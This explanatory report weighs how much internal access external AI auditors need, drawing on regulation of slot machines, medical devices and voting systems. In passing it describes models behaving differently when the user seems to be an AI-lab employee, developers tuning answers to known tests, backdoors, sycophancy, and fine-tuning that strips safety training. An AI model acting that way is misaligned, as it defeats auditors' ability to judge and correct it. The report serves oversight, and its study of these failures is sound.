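# How much internal access external AI auditors need: lessons from gambling machines, medical devices and voting systems

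## What does access to the inside of an AI system mean?

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the company that builds it, by someone outside the company who reports what they found. Demand for audits is growing because a handful of companies build the most capable systems and keep most of the details private. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) had agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. People disagree about how much auditors should be able to see. Some think it is enough for auditors to send the system questions and read its replies. Others would also give them access to the numbers inside the model, the code, the training data, the company's records and its staff.

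Regulators of gambling machines, medical devices and voting systems already deal with software that its makers prefer to keep secret and whose faults ordinary users are unlikely to notice. Some can demand the source code and check that the version in use is the one they approved, so their experience gives some idea of the benefits and drawbacks of deeper access.

### Source code, compiling and hashes

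Programmers write software as source code, which other programmers can read. For many programs, a program called a compiler then translates the source code into machine instructions, which a processor can run but people can read only with great effort. A reviewer who has studied the source code has therefore not studied the instructions that the customer's machine runs. Someone has to show that those instructions were compiled from the reviewed code, and the surest way is to supervise the compiling or repeat it.

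A hash helps with the next step, checking whether a program has changed since it was approved. It is a short fingerprint, often 64 characters long, that a standard formula computes from the entire content of a file. Changing even one comma produces a completely different hash. An inspector can record the hash of an approved program, then compute it again a year later on a machine in the field and compare the two. A match shows that the program is the same, but not that it is any good.

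### One prompt through a language model

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, has source code too, but its answers depend mostly on its weights. These are numbers, typically billions of them, that are adjusted gradually during training. To run the model, the code loads the weights and uses them in a long series of multiplications and additions on the user's text.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced what happens between input and output when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, is given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Such a model cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, one component moves information between token positions and another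 processes the information at each position. The intermediate numbers are called activations. They are computed anew for each prompt, while the model's weights stay the same.

The researchers identified patterns of activation, which they call features, that track recognisable concepts. On this prompt, features for Dallas strengthened features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour the output "Austin". To test this explanation, the researchers changed the activations partway through the computation. The model named other state capitals when they suppressed the Dallas features, and produced words that are not capitals when they suppressed the "say a capital" features. When they replaced the Texas features with California features found using a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

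A user sees only "Austin", and would see the same word if the model had memorised the sentence. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that the model used the two-step route and a shortcut alongside it. But their method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, it works through a simplified stand-in for the real model, and the cases they published are the successes. An auditor given all of a model's activations could, for now, interpret only some of them.

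At the end of the stack, the model produces a raw score, or logit, for every token it could output next. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. The probability of token *i* is e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all tokens *j*, where *z_i* is the logit of token *i*. If "Austin" scored 9 and "Houston" 6, "Austin" would be e³, or about 20, times as probable. The system uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

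A gradient measures how much a chosen quantity, such as the logit for "Austin", would change if each weight or input number changed slightly. Training uses gradients to improve the weights. An auditor can instead leave the weights alone and use gradients to search for an input that makes the model fail. Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training on new examples. It changes the weights, so the result is technically a different model.

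### Code-level and activation-level access

Access to the code and access to the inside of the model give an auditor different things. The source code shows how the developer trained the model and serves it to users, such as what the training program rewarded or which filters stand between the model and the public. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives the example of Facebook's News Feed, where around 2017 one of the ranking objectives gave "reactions" five times the weight of "likes". Facebook's data scientists found that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the company did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the objective early could at least have asked the company to justify that weighting.

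However, code alone does not determine how a trained model behaves. The same training procedure or architecture can produce models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, because the result also depends on the data and the initial weights. Cen and Alur give this as a reason why nobody can draw precise conclusions about a system from its training procedure alone. In the Dallas example, the link between Dallas and Texas is in the weights and appears in the activations when the prompt requires it, but an auditor would not find it by reading the program that runs the model line by line. Activations show what the model computes on an input, but not why the developer chose its training data or whether the safety filter was switched on.

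### Four levels of access

The usual terms for access come from security and software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applied them to AI audits and added the term "outside-the-box". One of its examples is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model shifts its answers to suit the user's politics.

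| Access | What the auditor has | What the auditor can do about the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Ask the same question as a conservative and as a liberal, and compare the answers |
| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as probabilities or selected activations | Look for a shift in the probability of "yes" even where both users get the answer "yes" |
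| White-box | All weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune | Test whether a small classifier can read the user's politics from the activations |
| Outside-the-box | Source code, training data, documents, logs, internal test results, staff | Check whether the people who rated answers during training favoured flattering ones |

Casper and colleagues argue that if no classifier can identify a user's political side from the model's activations, the auditor has stronger evidence that the model will not pander in this way than any number of well-behaved answers could give. The test is less informative when the classifier succeeds, because a model may represent a user's politics without adjusting its answers to suit them. The auditor would still have to show that the representation affects the answers. A classifier may also fail just because it is a poor one.

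Casper and colleagues also describe *de facto* white-box access, in which auditors run whatever analysis they like through an interface but cannot copy the weights. They class it as grey-box access, though very close to white-box, and it permits almost every technique that full white-box access does.

Other writers define these categories differently. Cen and Alur count source code and the training procedure as part of white-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has logs, system prompts (the developer's or deployer's standing instructions to the model) and records of the tools the model used, but cannot see the model's internals. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish access to the model, information about it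 and the time allowed, and combine the three into access levels AL1 to AL3. Under their definition, a black-box evaluator may also see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text that some models write before answering. Others class that access as grey-box. Auditors who report "grey-box access" therefore tell readers little unless they also list what the developer gave them.

### Is black-box access enough?

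The current debate goes back largely to Casper and colleagues, who start from the limits of testing a model by its answers. Such tests can reveal a failure but can't prove that there are none, because a language model has far too many possible inputs to try. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and the failures they most need to find, such as backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour), tend to lie outside the usual test sets. A developer who learns what the tests are can also adjust the model's answers on them without fixing the underlying flaw.

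With black-box access, an auditor also cannot tell which part of a system produced an output. A refusal, for example, could come from the model or from a separate filter. Asking the model for its reasons does not help much, because the explanations language models give tend not to match the process that produced the answer.

Casper and colleagues argue that white-box access gives auditors better tools. Gradients make the search for failures faster and more thorough. People developed several of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using white-box methods on open models, then trying the same attacks on the closed ones. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples could almost entirely undo the safety training of some models, and querying the unmodified model does not measure that risk. Casper and colleagues do not claim that queries are useless, but they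 conclude that audit reports should disclose what access the auditors had and that anyone who wants more scrutiny should give auditors more access.

Cen and Alur, by contrast, treat black-box access as the minimum. Queries give direct evidence about the model being audited, and the same test works on systems with different designs. Queries are also easy to repeat and expose few trade secrets. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component. They doubt that auditors often need access to the whole training pipeline, but accept that queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions or working practices. The two papers agree more than their titles suggest, and differ mainly over how much access should be the default.

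Black-box results are not guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice, although Cen and Alur claim they are. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying the identity of the supposed user. The answers tended to be more cautious when that user was an employee of an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but they are enough to rule out a guarantee.

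Cen and Alur's more lasting contribution may be to ask whether auditors must prove that a system breaks a rule or developers must prove that it complies. Developers gain by handing over as little as possible when auditors presume compliance, but they have good reason to share their files when they must prove it themselves.

### What auditors get at present

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed practice at the leading AI companies as of January 2026. Most outside evaluators had only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. Government institutes in the United States and Britain and two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, had the deepest access. Between them, they had been given some chains of thought, model versions trained without the usual refusals, a limited set of internal documents and, as far as Brundage and colleagues knew, one staff interview.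 Outsiders rarely if ever saw activations, weights or training data.

Even the black-box testing was often restricted. Developers capped the number of queries, updated models in the middle of an evaluation, or swapped in weaker versions under heavy load without telling anyone. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

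*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes greater access, with trusted third-party auditors typically at grey-box level and regulators at grey-box or white-box level. But it outlines typical roles across AI as a whole, whereas Brundage and colleagues looked at what particular companies had actually granted. Brundage and colleagues' account is the better guide for the most capable models, although several of its authors work for organisations that would like more access.

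Some developers now offer more access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and giving those at Anthropic access comparable to its own risk teams'. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that having a million documents would leave them as stuck as having none.

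### Audits, evaluations and certification

Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation running it. An audit is broader and more formal. A qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, suggests that "evaluation" or "assurance" is a better word when the check is not independent, as when a product team checks its own system.

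Certification is a decision by an authorized body that a product meets a set standard. Cen and Alur list checking a technology against certification standards as one purpose of an audit. If a model might help someone carry out a cyberattack, an evaluation measures how much help it gives. An audit also checks whether the developer ran that test on the model it actually released, and whether it acted on the result. A certifier then certifies or rejects a particular version. Developers keep changing their AI systems, so that version may not last long, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

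## How do gambling regulators obtain game code and check the machines in use?

A slot machine is a computer that draws random numbers and turns them into wins and losses. Players cannot work out the odds by looking at the machine, and whoever controls the program could make a lot of money by changing a few lines of code. Regulators therefore approve one version of the program, record its hash and expect to find the same version on the casino floor. In Nevada, the Gaming Commission writes the rules and the Gaming Control Board inspects the machines.

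### No approval, no sale

Manufacturers must disclose their code to Nevada's regulator if they want to sell gaming machines in the state. Under the Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026), a manufacturer may not distribute a gaming device in Nevada, and a casino may not offer it for play, until the regulator has approved it or ordered a field test. Anyone who runs an unapproved machine, or an approved one with a significant unapproved change, can be disciplined under section 463.305 of the Nevada Revised Statutes (2026).

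The rules concentrate on what Regulation 14 calls the "control program", which is any code, in source or executable form, "which affects the result of a wager by determining win or loss". It includes the code that generates random numbers, turns them into symbols, decides whether the player has won and pays out, as well as the accounting functions and the software that checks whether the other software is genuine. The definition excludes graphics and sound unless players need them to understand the game, so a manufacturer can change decorative artwork without approval.

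### What the manufacturer hands over

The manufacturer first takes its program to a private test laboratory. Gaming Laboratories International (GLI), which tests machines for regulators around the world, asks for the complete source code, images of the compiled program and the calculations behind the payback percentage. It also asks where the machine's memory holds the winning combinations and the random number generator's starting value, and how to change them. With that information, a tester can set up a rare jackpot and check whether the machine pays it correctly, instead of playing for months in the hope of hitting one.

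GLI also publishes a standard for slot machines, GLI-11, and released version 3.0 after reviewing thousands of comments from regulators, manufacturers and casinos (GLI, 2016). The standard has no legal force of its own, but many jurisdictions base their rules on GLI's standards, and some adopt them whole. The Maine Gambling Control Board's *Slot Machine and Electronic Table Game Standards* (2021) makes version 3.0 binding on every slot machine shipped to the state. A private firm can therefore write the standard and also earn fees for testing machines against it.

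Until recently, Nevada's regulator also collected the code. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *New Gaming Device Approval Request Form* (2025) required manufacturers to submit all source code and executable software. In March 2026 the head of the Board's technology division dropped both requirements (Eberwein, 2026, *Updated Submission Standards and Forms*). The Board's *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* (2026) still require a technical description signed under penalty of perjury, the mathematics of every paytable, hardware diagrams and the laboratory's certificate number. By contrast, the Mississippi Gaming Commission's *Information Required for New Gaming Device Approval* lists all source code, the compiled program and either the compiler or access to it.

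In an ordinary approval, only the laboratory reads a game's source code, but the Board can still inspect both machines and laboratories. It can demand two working models of a new machine, take them apart and destroy components in the process. It can also enter a laboratory's premises at any time, and laboratories must keep everything that manufacturers submit. An official could presumably still read the source code there, but would now need a reason to go and look.

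### Who reads the code, and who pays

*Gaming Device Control Programs*, from the Alcohol and Gaming Commission of Ontario, requires an independent source code review for every new control program in the province. The reviewer traces the code from the random number request to the point where the outcome is settled, and confirms that no other routine alters or bypasses the result. The reviewer must also account for every other use of the random number generator, such as shuffling cards or choosing a bonus, and confirm that nothing hidden in the code can affect the game.

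Ontario defines independence loosely, however. An accredited laboratory can do the review, or the supplier can authorise a person or group not directly involved in developing the machine. This appears to allow one team at a company to certify another team's work.

Nevada is stricter about who may do the testing. A laboratory must register with the Board, hold accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 (the international standard for testing laboratories) and have no financial interest in any manufacturer, distributor or casino operator. Its own employees must carry out the tests, using methods the Board has approved, unless the Board's chair permits an exception. For a year, someone who joins from a manufacturer may not certify a product they worked on there. The laboratory signs its conclusions under penalty of perjury and must report any attempt to influence it improperly.

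The manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory, and the two agree on the fee between themselves. A laboratory known for being slow or difficult may lose customers. To deter dishonesty, Nevada's regulator can revoke a laboratory's registration, and if it finds the laboratory unsuitable, every licensed manufacturer must cut ties with it. The manufacturer also pays for the Board's own review, at $200 an hour for a new device, with a minimum deposit of $13,000.

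Britain relies on private testers too. The Gambling Commission's *Remote and machine regulation*, a reply to a member of the public who suspected rigged machines, explains that some gambling products need testing by an approved "test house" before release. Companies that make gaming machines, their software or online gambling software must use a suitably accredited test house. The Commission publishes a list of test houses and can enforce this through conditions on operating licences. The reply does not mention source code, so it doesn't show how much code British test houses read in addition to running the programs. Since March 2026, Nevada's system has looked more like Britain's, with the regulator supervising the testers and examining their results.

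### Matching the source to the program

Reviewing source code is of little use if the manufacturer installs a different program. The New Zealand Gazette's *Gaming Machine Regulations* (2003) addressed this by requiring complete source code that compiled into a program identical to both the one submitted for evaluation and the one in use at gambling venues. The rules also required helpful comments in the code and warned that poor comments could greatly reduce confidence in a review.

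Nevada requires slightly less. The laboratory must attest that the source code it reviewed produced software "materially identical" to the production software it tested. The word "materially" is useful because two compilations of the same source can differ harmlessly, for instance when the compiler writes the date into the file, but someone must then decide which differences are harmless. Under the submission requirements published by GLI (2016), the laboratory compiled the source itself and compared checksums, which are short values calculated from a file, with those of the manufacturer's files. Voting-system regulators use a supervised version of this step, called a trusted build.

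The laboratory then records a hash of each relevant file as it will appear on an installed machine. Nevada's default formula is SHA-1, which produces 160 bits, usually written as 40 characters. In 2017, researchers constructed two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A dishonest manufacturer could in principle prepare an innocent program and a rigged one together so that their hashes matched. An outsider would have to match the hash of an existing honest program, which is much harder, and nobody has a practical method for doing it. Regulation 14 allows other methods if the Board's chair approves them.

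### Checks on the casino floor

Much of the checking is automatic. Under the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026), a machine must authenticate its programs whenever someone turns it on, resets the game or opens the door. If the check fails, the machine must not run the program and must stay out of play until the operator intervenes. When games run from a central server, the system must also check the server's programs at least once every 24 hours and keep the results for 90 days.

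Inspectors can also ask for a fresh hash and compare it with the laboratory's record. They usually do this with a protocol called GAT (game authentication terminal), which lets them connect to the machine from outside. The Missouri Code of State Regulations' *Electronic Gaming Device Authentication* requires a port for this purpose so that state agents don't have to remove the circuit board. Checking many machines can still be cumbersome, as GLI (2023) acknowledged. Ontario goes further by requiring that casinos' monitoring systems be able to request the hashes remotely, according to the AGCO.

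Plugging into a port is easier than removing the memory chip and reading it on separate equipment, but it relies on the machine's own software to calculate the hash correctly. A tampered machine might report the old, correct value instead. Nevada requires machines to support a variant called HMAC, which mixes a key into the calculation. If the inspector picks a new key each time, the machine cannot just repeat a stored value. It could still run the calculation on a clean copy of the code hidden elsewhere in its memory, which helps explain why the standard also requires machines to search alterable storage for programs that should not be there.

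Ontario accepts a cyclic redundancy check (CRC) in place of a cryptographic hash. A CRC is good at detecting accidental damage to a file but offers little protection against deliberate tampering, because a competent cheat can alter a program and then adjust a few spare bytes so that its CRC matches the original.

### What happens when the program changes

Manufacturers go on fixing bugs and adding games after approval. In Nevada the normal route for a change to a control program is to obtain a new certificate from the laboratory, then the regulator's approval, and only then install the update. The Board also allows faster routes:

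| Type of change | Needed before installation | When the laboratory comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Standard modification | Laboratory certificate and regulator's approval | Before installation |
| Emergency fix for cheating or a malfunction | Approval from the Board's chair | Manufacturer submits the fix within 15 days of approval |
| Online gaming, no regulatory effect (such as a database improvement) | Notice to the Board | Certificate due in a submission within 180 days |
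| Online gaming, minor change to a regulated function | Board's approval | Certificate due in a submission within 180 days |

For a standard modification, the manufacturer must describe every change in full sentences, in both technical and lay terms. The Board does not accept logs that programming tools generate automatically. The laboratory must report any change the manufacturer left out, so it cannot rely on the manufacturer's list alone.

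The online routes allow customers to use altered software for about six months before an independent laboratory has certified it, although the Board limits these routes to changes that do not affect the calculation of gaming revenue. Nevada also has a trial programme that lets the public play new devices for up to 270 days, with a possible 90-day extension, before a laboratory certifies them. The casino must tell customers that the machine is part of a trial.

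The state has made faster approval a priority. Since July 2025, the Board's chair has been able to approve a new device alone, whereas previously both the Board and the Commission had to vote. Vixio's *Regulatory Influencer*, a trade publication, reported that regulators hoped to get new devices onto casino floors within 50 to 60 days of submission. That would be quick for a casino game, but it depends on the Board being able to trust certificates from laboratories paid by the manufacturers.

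### Three failures

Ronald Harris was a programmer at the Nevada Gaming Control Board whose job was to find flaws in gambling software. In the early 1990s he used his position to alter certain slot machines so that they paid out when someone inserted coins in a particular order. He later used his knowledge of a keno game, a kind of electronic lottery, to predict its numbers. The scheme ended in 1995, when an accomplice tried to collect a large keno prize in Atlantic City and the casino became suspicious.

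Deeper access for the regulator would not have stopped Harris, because he was the person who used that access on its behalf. He could read code that the manufacturers kept from everyone else, and his colleagues had little reason to check his work. Players were also unlikely to expose the altered machines by entering the right sequence of coins by chance. Comparing the installed programs with a trusted record could have exposed the machines, provided someone other than Harris kept the record and made the comparison. It would not have detected his cheating at keno, because he exploited his knowledge of that game's program without altering it.

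Nevada now requires laboratories to run background checks on their testers and to have colleagues review the testers' work. Fewer of the Board's own staff handle source code because the Board has stopped collecting it, though nobody there gave that as the reason for the decision. Some of the risk of insider misuse has moved to the laboratories, whose employees still read all the code.

Eddie Tipton rigged lottery software while working for its developer. As head of information security at the US Multi-State Lottery Association, he wrote software for the computers that drew winning numbers in several states. He added code that made the draws predictable on a few days of the year, and he and people close to him claimed prizes or tried to. He pleaded guilty in 2017.

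Tipton's machines drew numbers properly on almost every day of the year, so someone testing a long run of results would have found nothing wrong. Access to the program eventually exposed the extra instructions, when investigators examined a draw computer that had survived from Wisconsin. A reviewer using Ontario's checklist would look for this kind of routine, because the checklist requires tracing every path from the random number to the result. But according to the investigators, Tipton installed the code after a security firm had audited the machine. If so, even a perfect source code review would have missed it, and the lottery needed someone outside Tipton's control to compare the program in the draw room with the audited one.

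In the third case, a casino in St Louis noticed in 2014 that some of its older slot machines were losing money in an odd way. Players working for a group based in Russia had been recording the machines' results. The group used these recordings to work out what was coming and tell the players when to press the button. Nobody had tampered with the machines, and they were running the programs they were supposed to run, so every one would have passed a hash check.

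Most software random number generators use a formula to calculate each number from the one before. A toy version might multiply the last number by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 7, it produces 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13 and 4, then returns to 7. Every number from 0 to 15 turns up equally often, so a simple count of frequencies finds no bias, but anyone who knows the formula and the last number can work out the next one. Real generators are far more complicated, but many can be predicted in the same way.

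Laboratories already had enough access to discover this. The analysis described by GLI (2016) combined a review of the generator's source code with statistical tests and software verification. The problem was the standards' requirements, because a generator that only has to look random can pass even if an opponent who learns how it works could predict its output. The Russian group had evidently learned enough without a regulator's help.

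Ontario has since closed the gap by requiring a cryptographic generator in newly developed control programs submitted after 1 July 2020. The AGCO's *Casino Electronic Gaming Devices and Gaming Systems Minimum Technical Standards* (2019) defines this as a generator that withstands an intelligent attacker who has its source code. Nevada will require a cryptographically secure generator in devices approved from 1 January 2027. Its rules for software generators in devices approved earlier are weaker. These generators must not start from the same fixed value each time or draw numbers in advance for later games, and they must keep cycling in the background at least 100 times a second on average. The cycling makes the result depend on exactly when the player presses the button, and the players in St Louis had learned to time that press.

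## How do medical device regulators assess software, and when do they see the code?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices can go on sale in the United States, including the software that runs ventilators, pacemakers and drug pumps. A bug in that software can kill someone, but the FDA normally sees less code than a laboratory that tests slot machines does. Its reviewers mostly read the manufacturer's own account of how it designed and tested the software, and its inspectors can visit the factory to check that account.

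### What the manufacturer submits

The FDA's current guidance, *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023), replaced guidance from 2005. It sets out the minimum documentation that FDA reviewers generally need and divides submissions into two levels, Basic and Enhanced. The guidance isn't binding, and a manufacturer can send different documents if they satisfy the law.

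A device needs Enhanced documentation if a software failure could create a probable risk of death or serious injury. Other devices need only Basic documentation. Manufacturers must judge the risk as if their safeguards did not exist, so a dangerous pump needs Enhanced documentation even if it has a good alarm. *Final Guidance* (2023), an FDA webinar for manufacturers, gives a forehead thermometer as an example of a Basic device and a hospital ventilator as an example of an Enhanced one. The manufacturer chooses the level and explains its choice, although the FDA expects Enhanced documentation for certain blood-bank products and generally for Class III devices, the highest-risk class.

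| Document | Basic | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|
| Software description, risk file, requirements, architecture diagrams | Submitted | Submitted |
| Detailed design specification | Stays with the manufacturer | Submitted |
| Development and maintenance practices | Summary, or a declaration that the company follows parts of the standard IEC 62304 | Summary and full plans, or a declaration covering more of the standard |
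| Tests of the whole system | Full protocol and report | Full protocol and report |
| Tests of single units and of how they work together | Summary | Full protocols and reports |
| Version history and known unresolved bugs | Submitted | Submitted |

The list does not include source code at either level. The guidance mentions code inspections, but as checks that manufacturers can carry out themselves. Reviewers may ask for more information if they need it to judge a device's safety, and that could presumably include code. Manufacturers identify the program by the number of the version they intend to release, not by a hash, and include an explanation if the documents describe a different version.

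The documents should fit together so that a reviewer can follow each hazard from the risk file to a test. Suppose a pump's keypad sometimes registers one press as two, so that a nurse who types 10 sets a rate of 100. The risk file would list and number this hazard. The requirements would include a rule that the pump ignore a second press within, for example, a twentieth of a second of the first. The design specification would show which part of the program enforces the rule, and a test report would record whether it worked. A reviewer can spot a missing step without reading any code, but has to trust the manufacturer that the program matches the design.

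The FDA tries to limit wishful thinking in these files. Companies often can't estimate how likely a software failure is, and when they can't, the guidance advises them to assume it will happen and focus on the consequences. Design records written long after the programming also count against a company, because they suggest the programmers weren't following a design.

For devices that use machine learning, the FDA also asks which models the company used, where the training data came from and what the company did about bias. In Casper and colleagues' terms for AI audits, this is outside-the-box information. In its guidance, the FDA does not ask for the model's weights.

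### Standards, inspections and lists of components

IEC 62304 is an international standard for developing and maintaining medical software. It covers practices such as planning work, controlling changes, tracking versions and dealing with bugs, but does not set how accurate a product must be. The standard sorts software into classes A, B and C according to how badly a failure could hurt someone, and class C software has to meet the most requirements. A company that declares it follows the relevant clauses does not have to describe those practices to the FDA in detail, which saves time but means the reviewer has to take more on trust.

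Factory inspections are the main check on that trust. Inspectors compare a company's records with its own procedures and with the FDA's quality rules. Since February 2026, those rules have incorporated ISO 13485, the international quality management standard for device companies. If a company does not correct violations, the FDA can take it to court, pursue fines or seek to seize its products.

Since 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has also required manufacturers to submit a software bill of materials for devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. This document lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software components in the product. When someone discovers a flaw in a popular encryption library, the manufacturer can quickly look up which of its devices contain that library. The list does not help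 find mistakes in code the manufacturer wrote itself.

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, a notified body assesses all but the lowest-risk devices, rather than a central agency like the FDA. Notified bodies are usually private companies and are designated by a national authority. The manufacturer chooses and pays its notified body, as with Nevada's test laboratories. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and reviews technical documents, which must describe how the manufacturer developed the software and summarise the test results. It then returns at least once a year, and makes an unannounced visit at least once every five years. The technical documents do not normally include source code, although the EU's AI Act gives authorities access to it in some circumstances.

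### Infusion pumps: when the FDA offered to analyse code

An infusion pump delivers fluids such as painkillers or nutrients into a patient's body at a set rate. US healthcare facilities had more than two million of them in 2006. FDA's *White Paper* (2010) counted about 56,000 reports of adverse events associated with the pumps from 2005 through 2009, including many injuries and deaths. Manufacturers carried out 87 recalls in the same period. Fourteen were in the most serious category, used when there is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, and 70 were in the second most serious. Medical Design Briefs, a trade magazine, reported more than 500 deaths from device-related problems.

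Users caused some of these events, but the FDA concluded that many resulted from poor design and engineering. Software defects were among the most common problems. Some pumps gave false alarms, and others failed to sound an alarm when something went wrong. The double keypress described earlier was a real fault, known as key bounce, that occasionally made one pump register a single zero twice.

The FDA admitted that dealing with failures case by case had not worked. In April 2010 it proposed that manufacturers submit more design information and warned that it might withhold clearance until inspectors had visited the factory. It also invited manufacturers of new or modified pumps to submit their code before the formal review, so that FDA specialists could run static analysis on the code.

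Static analysis means using a program to examine code without running it. If a pump calculates its flow rate by dividing volume by time, the analyser can search the possible paths through the code for one that divides while the time is still zero. A tester might never press the buttons in the order that triggers this error. The technique suits pumps because their software may contain more than 100,000 lines, according to the FDA, and a person reading that much code gets tired and can miss errors.

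The offer was voluntary, so a manufacturer with something to hide could ignore it. Medical Design Briefs reported in 2011 that the FDA also used CodeSonar, a commercial code analyser, to investigate complaints and work out why devices had failed in use. The agency evidently had people who could analyse code, but the 2010 initiative did not require manufacturers to hand over their code in order to sell a pump.

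Static analysis could not have caught all of the FDA's examples. It can't predict that a nurse will mistake pounds for kilograms on a confusing screen, or detect a cracked housing or a failing battery. It might even miss key bounce, because the trouble starts with the physical key and the code that reads the key may contain no obvious error. The FDA later judged that it had carried out the initiative successfully, though safety problems with pumps persisted. It planned to keep relying on adverse event reports and factory inspections.

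### Pacemakers: what outsiders found after approval

In August 2016 the investment firm Muddy Waters published a report, based on research by the security company MedSec, alleging that heart devices made by St. Jude Medical were open to attack. Muddy Waters had bet that St. Jude's share price would fall, so it stood to profit from the allegations. St. Jude sued both firms for defamation. *Holes found in report on St. Jude medical device security* (University of Michigan, 2016) reports that a team at the university reproduced experiments behind the allegations within days and came to very different conclusions.

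That autumn, lawyers for Muddy Waters had outside experts check MedSec's work. One of them, the cryptographer Matthew Green, described the exercise in *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical*. The experts confirmed MedSec's most serious claim, that someone could modify a device meant only for monitoring patients at home and use it to send commands to an implanted defibrillator from several feet away, including commands to deliver electric shocks. Green was paid for a few days' work, which is a reason for some caution. But in January 2017 the FDA and the Department of Homeland Security publicly confirmed weaknesses in the home monitor, and St. Jude released a patch, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

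The manufacturer had not given MedSec any source code, but MedSec copied program files from the equipment that clinics use to adjust the implants. The manufacturer had not disguised these files, so MedSec could easily convert them back into readable source code. Green and the other experts saw in this code that the manufacturer had invented its own security scheme, which was much weaker than standard cryptography, and that a single universal code could bypass it. An official reviewer with the original source code could have found the same flaws with less effort.

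An outside assessment that St. Jude commissioned, dated April 2014, had already identified the universal unlock code in its high-voltage devices as an exploitable hazard. FDA's *Warning Letter* (2017) cited the assessment after inspectors visited the company's site in Sylmar, California, in February 2017, a month after Abbott bought the company. The company's risk files listed the code only as a safety measure, because it allowed communication with the device in an emergency. The files rated the remaining security risks as acceptable, although the outside assessors had found that several were not adequately controlled.

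The inspectors also noticed a gap in the company's testing. The home monitor was supposed to open its network ports only to authorised equipment, but the company had tested only that the ports opened for this equipment, not that they stayed closed to everything else. A careful reader of the test plan could have noticed this without seeing any code.

Other findings concerned the batteries, and code review would not have uncovered them. The FDA examined 42 of the company's reports on returned products and found that it had repeatedly recorded the cause of early battery failure as undetermined, even where its supplier had evidence of a short circuit. In November 2014, management and the company's medical advisers heard in presentations that the problem had not directly caused any deaths or serious injuries, when in fact there had been a related death.

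In August 2017 Abbott also issued a software update for several of its pacemaker models. CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), a US government advisory, credited MedSec with finding weaknesses that could let a nearby attacker change a pacemaker's settings or drain its battery. The recall covered 465,000 devices implanted in the United States, with no known reports of harm to patients, according to the American Hospital Association (2017). SC Magazine, citing the BBC, gave a worldwide figure of 745,000.

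Patients had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes and did not require surgery. The update carried risks, including a small chance that the pacemaker would stop working altogether. CISA passed on advice that, for patients who depended on their pacemakers, doctors consider doing the update only where a temporary pacing system and a replacement pacemaker were at hand. Fixing the fault before the devices were implanted would have been much simpler.

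### AI devices that change after approval

Manufacturers of AI devices often want to retrain their models as they collect more data. A significant change ordinarily requires a new submission to the FDA. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

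Under the FDA's final guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and their likely effects. For example, a company that sells software for flagging possible strokes on brain scans might have a plan that allows it to retrain the model on images from new scanners. It could release each new version without a new submission if that version still caught at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test cases and raised no more false alarms than before. It would have to go back to the FDA if it wanted the software to detect tumours too. The guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

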